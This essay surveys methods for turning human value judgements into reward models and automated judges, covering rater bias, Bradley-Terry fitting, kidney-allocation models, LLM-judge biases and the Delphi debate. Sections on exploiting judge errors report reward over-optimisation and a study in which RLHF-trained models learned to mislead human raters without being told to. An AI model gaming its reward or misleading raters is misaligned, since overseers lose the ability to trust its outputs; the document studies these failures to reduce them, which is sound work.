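A consistency filter would keep the wrong rater. If both raters scored requests twice and the developer counted any gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent, A would be inconsistent on about 3% of requests and B on about 48%. The filter would remove B and keep A, although fitting a model would have averaged out B's noise anyway. This is no reason to seek out noisy raters, but a rater's consistency is a poor guide to how good a model of that rater will be. Without an answer key, the developer cannot see the two biases that determine which rater's model is better.

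#### When the example holds

The example needs a lot of data. When *n* is much larger than *k*, a linear formula with *k* weights fitted to *n* judgements has roughly noise² × *k*/*n* of noise left in its predictions. With 11 weights and 200 judgements from each rater, the total error is about 101 for A's model and 28 for B's. This formula does not apply directly to a reward model built from a large language model, because such a model has billions of adjustable numbers. It can memorise individual mistakes if the developer trains it for too long on too few ratings.

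The noise must also be unrelated to the content of the cases. Dawes set this condition in 1971, in a passage quoted in *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013), a summary of his paper by the investment firm Alpha Architect. He wrote that a model will extract the valid principles that people follow badly, as long as their departures from those principles are not systematically related to the facts they are considering. His examples of causes of harmless departures were fatigue, headaches and boredom.

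Rater fatigue is harmless noise only if it affects all cases alike. A tired rater may skim long replies and miss their good points. This lowers the scores of long replies in particular, and a model trained on those scores learns a bias against length.

A bias that is the same in every case, such as A's 10 points, cancels out when the model compares two replies and matters only for a fixed cut-off. A bias in favour of polished replies does not cancel out, because it raises only those replies' scores.

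The model must also be able to represent the rater's rule. A linear model, which adds up points for each factor, cannot express a judgement such as "being on the waiting list counts for less if the other patient will die this week". If a rater makes that exception for a good reason, the model discards it along with the noise. A large neural network can learn such exceptions, but its flexibility also lets it learn more complicated prejudices.

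None of this removes a mistake that the raters share. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if people share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a simulation of them will weigh it wrongly too.

### The formula behind reward models

Most reward models learn from comparisons instead of scores. The standard way to fit them is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score *r*, called its reward, and assumes that a rater chooses reply 1 over reply 2 with probability

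*P*(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

The rationality parameter *β* describes how reliably raters choose the reply with the higher reward. When *β* is 0, they choose at random. If one reply's reward is 1 point higher, raters choose that reply 52% of the time when *β* is 0.1, 73% when *β* is 1 and 99% when *β* is 5.

The developer sets *β*, usually to 1, and then finds the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose 75 of 100 raters choose a polished reply over a plain but more accurate one. The best fit satisfies

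*β* × (*r*(polished) − *r*(plain)) = ln(75/25) ≈ 1.10

The polished reply leads by 1.10 points when *β* = 1 and by 2.20 points when *β* = 0.5, and it leads for any positive *β*. Using a single positive *β* for everyone can therefore account for raters being noisy, but not for raters who tend to prefer the wrong reply.

The formula also treats disagreement as noise. Suppose 60 raters are certain that a reply is acceptable and 40 are certain that it is not. The fitted reward would be the same if all 100 raters were unsure and leaned slightly towards acceptance. Losing this distinction may not matter much on a question of fact, but on a question of value, a developer may want to respond quite differently to a divided public than to an undecided one.

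### Discounting comparisons that look biased

A developer who suspects that certain choices are biased can give those choices a lower *β*. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model read each comparison and estimate the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then calculate

*β* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*θ* − *D*)))

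where *θ* is the level of suspicion at which *β* falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. With *θ* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, for instance, a choice with *D* = 0.2 gets a *β* of 0.95, and one with *D* = 0.8 gets 0.05.

This can reverse a majority. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer, each with a *β* of 0.05, and one rater chooses the sound answer with a *β* of 0.95. The answer with the larger total gets the higher reward, so the sound answer wins by 0.95 to 0.15.

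The estimate applies to the answer a rater chose rather than to the question as a whole. One of the test problems describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second answer, which cannot be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Discarding every answer to the question would also remove the verdicts of people who got it right, which Horter and colleagues keep at full weight.

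#### Datasets and results

Horter and colleagues used two existing sets of questions that tend to provoke biased answers. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases. CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29 biases, after they left out stereotyping because it is a social bias. They reduced each question to a pair of answers, one sound and one biased.

Horter and colleagues simulated all their raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of cases, usually three out of four. They trained reward models on these labels, used the reward models to train a language model, and counted how often the trained model gave the sound answer. Before this training, the language model had given the sound answer 42.4% of the time on CogBias.

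| Biased labels for each sound one (CogBias) | Sound answers with *β* fixed at 1 | Sound answers with *β* adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

As the algebra above predicts, other fixed values of *β* did no better, and neither did random ones. On BRU, with three biased labels for each sound one, the adjusted method reached 49.2% and the alternatives about 10%. BRU's test set had only 21 questions, too few to show a clear improvement over the untrained model. The training did not significantly affect the model's score on TruthfulQA, a separate test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

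The results depended heavily on how well the language model detected bias. On CogBias, it detected 21 biases with more than 85% accuracy, and the results for each of these improved by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed *β*. It detected four others less than 55% of the time, and the results for these improved by at most 1 point.

This makes it unclear what the raters contributed. When three labels in four are wrong, only the bias detector points towards the sound answer. A developer with such a good detector might do as well by training on its choices alone. Horter and colleagues' main comparisons, with fixed or random *β* and with the untrained model, do not settle this. The method also used some known answers. Horter and colleagues chose *k* and *θ* by checking accuracy on questions with an answer key, and on CogBias they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the detector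 where it tended to get the direction wrong.

With value judgements, the detector would have no such examples to learn from. The usual answer to the Linda problem breaks a rule of probability, so hardly anyone would object to discounting it. But if a rater puts loyalty to a friend above fairness to a stranger, a language model might call the choice in-group bias while the rater calls it a duty. Lowering *β* would then discount a moral view. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret people's choices only where psychologists have long-standing evidence of irrationality. This restriction would largely confine the method to the factual and statistical parts of a value judgement, where it could still be useful.

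### Predicting slow judgements from fast ones

Considered judgements take time, and a reward model needs many examples. At $30 an hour, a two-hour judgement costs $60, the price of 240 judgements that take 30 seconds each. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to train a model on many fast judgements and a few slow ones to predict what a person would say after careful thought.

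The dataset contains 26,551 judgements on two tasks. In one, people compared quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether politicians' statements were true and could search the web. Each person gave a probability that the statement was true, then had two chances to revise their estimate.

| | Comparing quantities | Political statements |
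|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Time for the fast judgement | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Additional time for the medium one | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Additional time for the slow one | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |

Evans and colleagues hid most of the slow judgements from their algorithms to simulate a cheap dataset. On the political statements, this raised the squared error of one of the best methods only from 0.123 to 0.127, but the method had little accuracy to lose, since predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.137. On the quantities, its error rose from 0.098 to 0.114, compared with 0.138 for always predicting 50%.

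Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset was inadequate, for three main reasons. The slow judgements were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, which left little difference for a model to learn. The median person answered only five questions per task, which made it hard to distinguish differences between people from noise. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the language technology of 2018 to learn which kinds of question people find difficult. One of the best methods ignored both the wording of the question and the identity of the person.

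Both tasks had factual answers, but Evans and colleagues saw no reason why the method should require them. They tried a third task, in which researchers rated how useful papers were for their own work, but could not get enough volunteers.

#### Later attempts

Researchers have since taken up parts of the idea. Horter and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Shivam Singhal, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan. It adjusts *β* based on how difficult a comparison seems, using signals such as the time a rater spent on it, so that a hurried choice on a hard question counts for less.

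Evans and colleagues had also suggested recording the steps people take while they deliberate, including their web searches. OpenAI did this for *WebGPT* (Nakano and colleagues, 2021). People answered questions by searching the web and collecting quotations, and a language model learned to imitate both the searching and the answers. OpenAI then trained a reward model on comparisons of answers and used it to pick the best of several answers from the language model. Raters preferred the chosen answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The questions were mostly requests for explanations, so the result is better evidence about research skills than about values.

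Current language models read questions far better than the algorithms of 2018, which removes one of the obstacles, but slow judgements about values are still scarce. A developer could start by having the same raters judge a small set of cases quickly and then carefully. The average difference between their quick and careful answers estimates the bias of quick answers relative to careful ones. If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 pairs estimate the average to within about 4 points either way. The developer could repeat this for each type of request and use the averages to correct the quick ratings.

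This would remove bias without an answer key, but only the bias that people correct when they have more time. Extra time made little difference to people's verdicts on short moral cases like the trolley problem, so a paired sample of those cases might contain almost nothing to correct.

### A proposal for allocating kidneys

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have made one of the most complete proposals for automating corrected value judgements. They begin with a transplant surgeon who told them about being woken at 3 a.m. and having a few minutes to decide which patient should receive a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. A model trained in advance could predict what the surgeon would have decided when rested and informed.

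Their method has seven steps:

1. **Ask what matters.** Members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators say which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.

2. **Edit the list.** The researchers merge duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that moral philosophers consider relevant.

3. **Test the list on new people.** This produces separate lists of features that people consider relevant, irrelevant or controversial. In early surveys, the vast majority excluded race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth. Almost all included urgency, waiting time and the chance of success. They were divided over mental health, criminal records and dependants.

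4. **Build conflicts.** The researchers describe pairs of patients in which some features favour one and some the other. They do this because people seem better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count.

5. **Collect decisions.** Participants choose a patient or flip a coin. The coin shows which differences they consider too small to matter.

6. **Fit a model to each person.** The model estimates how much weight that person gives each feature and how the features interact. A large number of children might count in a patient's favour, for example, but not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse.

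7. **Check the model on new conflicts.** The researchers compare its predictions with the person's actual choices, and improve it where it fails.

Because the features come from people's own reasons, a doctor could see why the model favours a patient. A network trained directly on the words of each case might predict choices equally well without showing why. The number of possible conflicts grows very quickly with the number of features, so the researchers can test only the most informative ones.

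#### Correcting for bias, ignorance and confusion

So far, the model predicts what people actually choose. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg then propose correcting it to predict what they would choose if they were informed, rational and impartial, in the spirit of ideal observer theory.

To reduce bias, the researchers would leave features such as race out of the descriptions. A postal code can still reveal a patient's race or wealth, so they would also compare how often the model favours black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and adjust it if the rates differ. They need data on race for this comparison, even though the model must not use race to choose.

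To correct for ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who know little about kidney disease treat a history of heavy drinking as equivalent to losing 6 years of life expectancy, and people who have read about its causes treat it as equivalent to losing 2. The corrected model would use 2 years. To detect confusion, they would vary the number of features shown. If a feature matters a great deal when participants see nine features but not when they see three, the participants may have been overwhelmed. To correct for the effects of order and wording, the model would predict what people would say after seeing both versions.

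Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tested all of these corrections. Each relies on an assumption that could fail. The ignorance correction takes the average change among people who read the information and applies it to people who did not, some of whom might have reacted differently. Someone also has to choose what the information says, and the death penalty studies showed how much that choice can matter. The confusion test may classify good judgement as confusion, because a feature can properly count for more or less depending on the rest of the case, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge.

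The model is meant to advise the surgeon, who would still decide. If its prediction matched the surgeon's decision, the surgeon could be more confident. If it didn't, the surgeon would have a reason to reconsider or call the ethics committee. A mismatch could reveal a slip made at 3 a.m. A match is weaker evidence, since a model of the surgeon's own past choices will share any bias the corrections missed.

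Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the whole method "artificial improved democracy", because it starts from surveys of the public and corrects for common errors. They also suggest combining the models of individuals into models of groups. This can be done in several ways, and they do not claim to know which is best.

#### How stable the preferences are

The proposal assumes that people have stable preferences about who should get a kidney, which a model can learn. Several of the same researchers later tested this assumption. For *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked people the same kidney allocation questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time. They changed their answers more often when they found a case difficult or took longer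 to answer.

If these changes are random, a model can average them out, as Goldberg's formulas did. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes that aren't random. More than 400 people judged pairs of patients in three to five sessions, and changed their answers to repeated cases about 6 to 20% of the time. For some participants, the weights in the models fitted to their answers also shifted noticeably between sessions. Simple models were less accurate for these less stable participants, and predictions became less accurate over time.

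Shifting weights are harder to handle than random slips, because a model fitted to all the sessions would average the person's past views, and the result might be a view they never held. The person may have improved their view by thinking about the problem between sessions, in which case the developer should use the latest answers, or they may just have been in a different mood. A developer can't tell which from the choices alone, and would need to ask people why they changed their minds and whether they stand by the new answer.

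### Automated judges modelled on expert panels

Language models have made it possible to copy an expert's stated reasoning as well as their verdicts. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes one commercial attempt to do this. Forum AI evaluates how chatbots answer political questions and recruits experts from national intelligence, journalism, academic research and foreign policy. Everything below about its method is the company's own account.

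Forum AI argues that experts are too few and too slow to check millions of answers a day, especially during breaking news, and that existing automated judges have little published evidence of validity on hard political questions. Its process has four stages:

1. Staff assemble a wide range of political topics and questions from online sources.
2. In long interviews, experts explain how they would assess an answer, for example whether it draws on varied sources and expresses the right amount of confidence. Staff turn these explanations into written criteria.
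3. The experts apply the criteria to real chatbot answers. Staff look for ambiguities and for cases where experts disagree, then revise the criteria and repeat the exercise until the experts' judgements are consistent.
4. Staff give a language model the criteria, the experts' verdicts and their reasoning, and refine it until its evaluations correlate strongly with theirs.

The company says the result "fairly represents what a group of human experts would conclude". It accepts that the automated judge will not match the experts in every case and captures their central tendency rather than their disagreements. The hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel of experts and the company's leadership.

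The account does not include accuracy figures, the number of experts, how often they agreed with one another, or how strongly their judgements correlated with the automated judge's. The most useful figure would come from cases that nobody had used to revise the criteria or the model. If two experts agreed on 80% of those cases, an automated judge that agreed with an expert on 79% would be a good copy, but one that agreed on only 65% would be adding errors of its own.

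Those errors could be of a kind that Goldberg's formulas did not have, because the formulas took their weights entirely from the psychologist. A language model already has political leanings from its training data, and these may affect its judgements wherever the written criteria are vague. The automated judge then has the panel's bias plus whatever bias the language model adds.

Revising the criteria until the experts agree has the same weakness as the calibration sessions that developers hold for ordinary raters. Agreement may increase because the criteria became clearer, or because they now leave out what the experts disagreed about. Forum AI could find out which by having two panels with different political leanings write criteria separately, building an automated judge from each set, and publishing how often the two judges disagree.

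## Does automation bring the problems back?

Critics of automated value judgements doubt that the benefits of carefully selecting and debiasing raters last once the raters' judgements are automated. They make five claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false: the automated judge inherits the raters' remaining bias, it adds biases of its own, other systems learn to exploit its errors, the corrections built into it already depend on somebody's values, and the people it judges never agreed to its use.

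### Inherited bias

An AI system can outperform the people who labelled its training data if something other than their opinion corrects the labels. *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) gives the example of lung cancer. The training data include early scans in which radiologists saw no cancer but later information showed it was there. A system that learns from the eventual diagnosis can pick up early signs that radiologists miss.

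Meier and colleagues proposed training a system on the verdicts of hospital ethics committees. No later test shows that a committee was wrong to continue a treatment. If committees give too little weight to a patient's pain, the system will do the same, and checking it against more committee verdicts will make it look accurate. In response to the proposal, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu conclude that the system could at best match the committees, though this would still help when there is no time to convene one.

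A system can outperform any single committee it learns from. Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists they copied because the formulas left out the psychologists' random errors, and Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that a system trained on many committees would probably do better than any one of them. But pooling the committees' judgements doesn't remove the errors that most of them share.

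Later facts can correct some of these shared errors. Suppose committees regularly overestimate how badly an operation will disable children. Hospitals can follow up the children and correct the estimate, much as a later diagnosis can correct the reading of a scan. A developer who records the factual estimates separately from the verdicts could retrain the part of the model that makes those estimates. No follow-up would show how much weight a disability deserves, so any shared bias about that weight would remain.

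A model trained on easy cases may also be unreliable on hard ones. According to Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, Meier's training cases were rather obvious. Most people agree that doctors should operate on an unconscious adult if the surgery is painful but very likely to save the patient's life. It is much less clear whether a child should spend three months in painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, as in the case of Charlie Gard, a British baby whose treatment was disputed in court. Lung cancer probably looks much the same in new patients as in earlier ones, but a trade-off that is right in an easy case may be wrong in a hard one. A developer who keeps only the verdicts on which good raters agree makes this problem worse, because the model then learns only from easy cases.

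Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest training a model on a very large number of ordinary people's judgements of short, simple cases that vary in intention, harm, autonomy and fairness. The model might then combine all these factors in a long case, where people tend to be swayed by whichever factor they are thinking about. They add that researchers may first need to check that the simple judgements stay the same when the wording changes. They offer no experiment to support the proposal, which still assumes that the pattern in simple cases extends to hard ones.

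### Biases the judge adds

Language models used as judges can react to features of an answer that have nothing to do with its quality. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models for six such biases and found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. Newer models have improved on some of these biases but not all.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, started with 972 pairs of answers, each with one answer labelled as better. They changed one thing at a time, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many verdicts changed. A model may also change its verdict when given the same prompt again, so they subtracted the rate at which that happened. They instructed every judge in the prompt to ignore the order and length of the answers.

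Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for one 2024 model and 21 for another. For five 2026 models, it changed at most 6. The 2026 models also showed no clear bias when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer or that a famous model had written it.

Newer judges were still affected by other cues. They were less likely to favour the better answer when it was given an emotional tone, an invented citation or extra words. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured padded answers, so that bias had reversed. Some of these reactions may be good judgement, since a careful reader would also mark down an answer that cites a nonexistent book, and rewriting an answer in an angry tone may make it less clear.

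Turning a general model into a specialised judge can make it more easily swayed by claims about what most people prefer. Perplexity Decider and Clef are built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B but give a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. When the prompt claimed that a majority preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts per 100 more than chance would explain, while the two specialised versions changed 26 and 27.

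#### Consistent but biased judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 automated judges for position bias. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a difference of 0.125, were also very consistent, with a reliability above 0.95 when they judged the same pairs again. A developer who chose an automated judge for its consistency could therefore pick one of the most biased, and choosing human raters for their consistency carries the same risk.

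The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict (under 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that padding affected verdicts more than order did. These tests measure different things, since a judge may show no overall preference for length among ordinary answers and still react when someone adds filler to one of them.

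A judge that favours its own text is a particular problem if a developer uses a model to help train its successor. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the judges it tested preferred their own outputs to some degree, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another. *Judging the Judges*, however, found that judges did not always favour text from their own family. Such preferences are hard to measure because a model that writes better answers deserves to win more often, whoever is judging.

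#### What a developer can do about them

Some of these biases are easier to remove from a machine than from a person. A developer can put each question to the judge in both orders and average the two probabilities, which cancels the order effect exactly because each answer appears once in each place. For the specialised judges, this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points. Large tests for bias are also affordable, since a thousand verdicts from the 2026 language models cost between $0.31 and $7.28. These tests don't need an answer key, as long as everyone agrees that the cue being tested should not matter.

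Combining several judges may help less, because judges that fail on the same prompts offer little more protection than one. Lukassen and colleagues found that specialised judges and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the prompts' estimated effects on the two groups. They also warn that tone and style may matter more when no answer is clearly correct, as with most value judgements.

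### Systems that exploit the judge's errors

An automated judge can be accurate on ordinary outputs and still fail when another system optimises against it. Suppose a language model writes *n* answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Assume that the answers' true quality and the judge's error are independent and that both follow a bell curve. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5.

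The variance of the judged scores is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so their standard deviation is about 1.118. If *m* is the average of the highest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve, the winner's expected scores are

judged score = 1.118 × *m*

true quality = judged score / 1.25

The judged score is divided by 1.25 because true quality accounts for 80% of the variance in judged scores. For 10 answers, *m* is about 1.54, so the winner's judged score is 1.72 and its true quality is 1.38. For 100 answers, *m* is about 2.51, so the judged score is 2.80 and the true quality is 2.24. The judge overestimates the winner by more as *n* grows, because a high score is partly luck. But the winner's true quality also keeps rising, so random error alone doesn't make the selection harmful.

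It becomes harmful if some bad answers get very high scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a convincing false source, that earns it a judged score of 6 when its true quality is −3.

| Number of answers | Judged score, random error only | True quality, random error only | Judged score, with the trick | True quality, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
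| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 3.11 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 5.13 | −0.83 |

Among 10 answers, the chance that at least one contains the trick is about 1%. Among 1,000 it is 63%, and if such an answer appears, the judge will almost certainly pick it. The judged score keeps improving while the true quality falls sharply. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the model learns to produce the trick more often instead of producing it only by chance.

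#### Over-optimised reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To have a known standard of quality, they let one large reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. For picking the best of *n* answers, they described the large model's score with the formula

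*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of a standard measure of how far the selected answers differ from the original model's usual ones (the KL divergence), and *α* and *β* are fitted constants. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and by *d* = *α*/*β* the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the damage.

This experiment could detect only errors that the small models made and the large one did not. If a reward model learns a prejudice from real raters, optimisation will exploit the prejudice and the raters will approve of the result.

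*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) had earlier compared reward scores with people's opinions. People liked a language model's summaries more after light optimisation against the reward model. With heavy optimisation they liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement.

#### Models that mislead raters

Models can also exploit the errors of human raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check either a model's answers to questions about long texts or programs it had written. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, although nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for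 the programs.

Replacing the automated judge with people would therefore not remove the problem. Automation does make the judge's errors much easier for a system in training to find, because the system can try far more outputs against a reward model than any group of raters could read. A careful rater with two hours might also notice a trick that a quick automated copy of that rater would reward.

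Developers can stop training early, penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, or collect new ratings of the outputs it now produces. They can also score each output with several reward models and use only the lowest score. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) found that methods of this kind almost eliminated over-optimisation in experiments similar to Gao's. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that groups of reward models reduced exploitation but did not end it, because the models shared some errors.

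A cue can also do damage without changing any verdicts. Four of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, including tone and order, moved the typical specialised judge's probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts while leaving its verdict the same. A developer who counts only changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but a system trained on the probabilities could still benefit from using the cue.

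### Value judgements behind the corrections

Before automating the raters' value judgements, someone has to decide which raters are reliable, which facts they need and which influences count as biases. If these decisions are also value judgements, the developer needs reliable people to make them, and someone has to choose those people too.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they only help people apply their own standards. When a participant reads new information, sees it as relevant, and changes their choice, both sides should agree that the later choice is better or at least closer to the participant's real values. This ends the regress because the participant makes the final judgement. They admit that bias can still enter when researchers edit the list of relevant features.

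The reply may apply to some reasons for supporting the death penalty but not others. Someone who supports the penalty only because they think it deters murder would probably agree that being wrong about deterrence is a mistake. Someone who wants retribution may already know all the facts. If a researcher tells this person that humans evolved a desire to punish because it helped their ancestors survive, it is unclear whether the researcher has found an error.

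Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare arguments of this kind to learning that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped our values in a similar way, by favouring what helped people reproduce, whether or not it was morally right.

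Philosophers have used such arguments against retribution, self-interest, favouring one's own species, and moral rules that forbid some acts whatever the consequences. A developer who accepts the last of these arguments could give less weight to raters who, in the Push case, refuse to push a person in front of the boxcar, while one who rejects it would weight them like any other rater. Many of those raters would probably deny that their refusal was an error, even after hearing where it came from, so a developer who "corrected" it would be applying a standard that they reject.

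The most ambitious version of the argument targets all human values at once. It leaves no way to correct them, because choosing a correction method would also depend on evolved values. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible, and note that the whole family of arguments is extremely controversial. They also point out that even an unsound argument can reduce how confident people should be in a value.

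Debunking arguments could also affect who gets to be a rater. Dale and Saad suggest that such an argument might justify excluding people whose preferences depend on discredited beliefs about in-groups and out-groups. But another might undermine an existing exclusion. For example, people might refuse to consider the preferences of digital minds only because their ancestors never had anything to gain by cooperating with such beings.

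Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI system to change its values too little in response to these arguments than too much. A system that learned to discount tribal loyalty because such loyalty leads people to neglect animals might also stop caring about friends and family. If the system changes too little, people can still correct it later, but a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous.

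This suggests correcting only what raters would themselves accept as a mistake. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that people often fail to apply such standards to themselves, so a developer could ask raters to approve the corrections before they learn how their own verdicts would change. This approach would not correct any prejudice that raters sincerely defend.

The regress arises whenever people are chosen to make moral decisions, including for juries and ethics committees. Automation adds scale and permanence, since a choice made once can affect millions of later verdicts.

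### Delphi and the question of legitimacy

Even a wise group of raters may have no right to decide for everyone else. This was one issue in the dispute over Delphi, a language model that generates moral judgements about short descriptions of actions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released it to the public in 2021. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to please your child as bad, and killing one to save your child as okay.

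Its training data combined several existing datasets, in which crowd workers had judged situations taken largely from the discussion site Reddit. Where the datasets recorded the workers' backgrounds, most were white and American. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, made several criticisms of the project:

- **Averaging.** The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, and a scale will show whether it is. Morality has no such check. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn those views.
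- **Description and prescription.** Delphi's creators called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes what people believe. But a system that answers "It's wrong" is telling someone what they ought not to do.
- **Lost debate.** Societies came to reject slavery because people dissented and argued. A model that simply issues verdicts gives nobody a way to challenge them.
- **Accountability.** A crowd worker can answer for their own judgement. Once a model combines it with thousands of others, the worker has no control over the result, and nobody clearly answers for it.
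- **Mixed data.** Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice and not a moral verdict.

Talat and colleagues therefore consider such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They would prefer to build in specific safety measures that, like seat belts in cars, protect people without requiring an understanding of ethics.

Delphi's creators put a notice on the demonstration telling people not to use its outputs as advice. Their revised paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2022), argued that AI systems used by millions already make decisions with moral implications. On this view, leaving moral judgement out of the training doesn't make those systems neutral. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) describes Delphi more modestly as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants.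 It bases the approach on Rawls's decision procedure, acknowledges Delphi's limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases, and explores combining learned judgements with explicit principles. Talat and colleagues had criticised the original team for consisting almost entirely of computer scientists. The philosopher Regina Rini co-wrote the 2025 article.

The new description answers part of the criticism, because a claim about what Americans would say is factual and a survey can check it. But the creators also show Delphi as a component of other AI systems. Once its predictions determine what another system does, they serve as instructions, and the people affected may not know that Delphi was involved.

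A model can output that 60% of people accept an act and 40% reject it without contradicting itself, so Talat and colleagues go too far when they argue that seeking diverse judgements means seeking a self-contradictory model. Jury learning keeps such divisions visible. The contradiction arises only if a developer demands a single verdict, and then the developer needs a fair way to choose one.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that a fair process must give people good reasons to accept a controversial verdict. These reasons can be epistemic (the verdict is probably right) or political (the verdict is the outcome of a legitimate process and should be accepted even if it is wrong). They argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles provide neither kind of reason where reasonable people disagree.

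Selecting and informing raters could supply some epistemic reasons, because it removes errors that most people recognise. It does little to supply political reasons, and may weaken them if the filters make the group less representative. Unlike citizens who lose a vote, most chatbot users never had a chance to take part in the rating.

How much this matters depends on what the system does. Dale and Saad suggest that a personal assistant may follow its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only its owner, but that a system that could shape humanity's future should not depend on any one person's wishes. For decisions in between, such as who gets a kidney, the people affected have a strong claim to know how the system decided and to appeal to a human. Some legal systems, including the European Union's, already give people the right to challenge certain automated decisions.

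### Whether people remain the source of human values

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that people could correct an AI system on the factual questions where its confidence was low. A more ambitious argument for keeping people involved applies to questions of value. A value is a human value only if humans hold it, so humans are by definition the source of information about human values. A machine would still have to consult people in new situations, however well it predicted their answers.

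One objection is that people can be the source of a value and still report it inaccurately. People give different answers in different contexts, and some reject their earlier answers on reflection. People might even prefer to leave certain decisions to a nonhuman process. The argument therefore needs a weaker form, in which an action fits human values if people would endorse it under good conditions.

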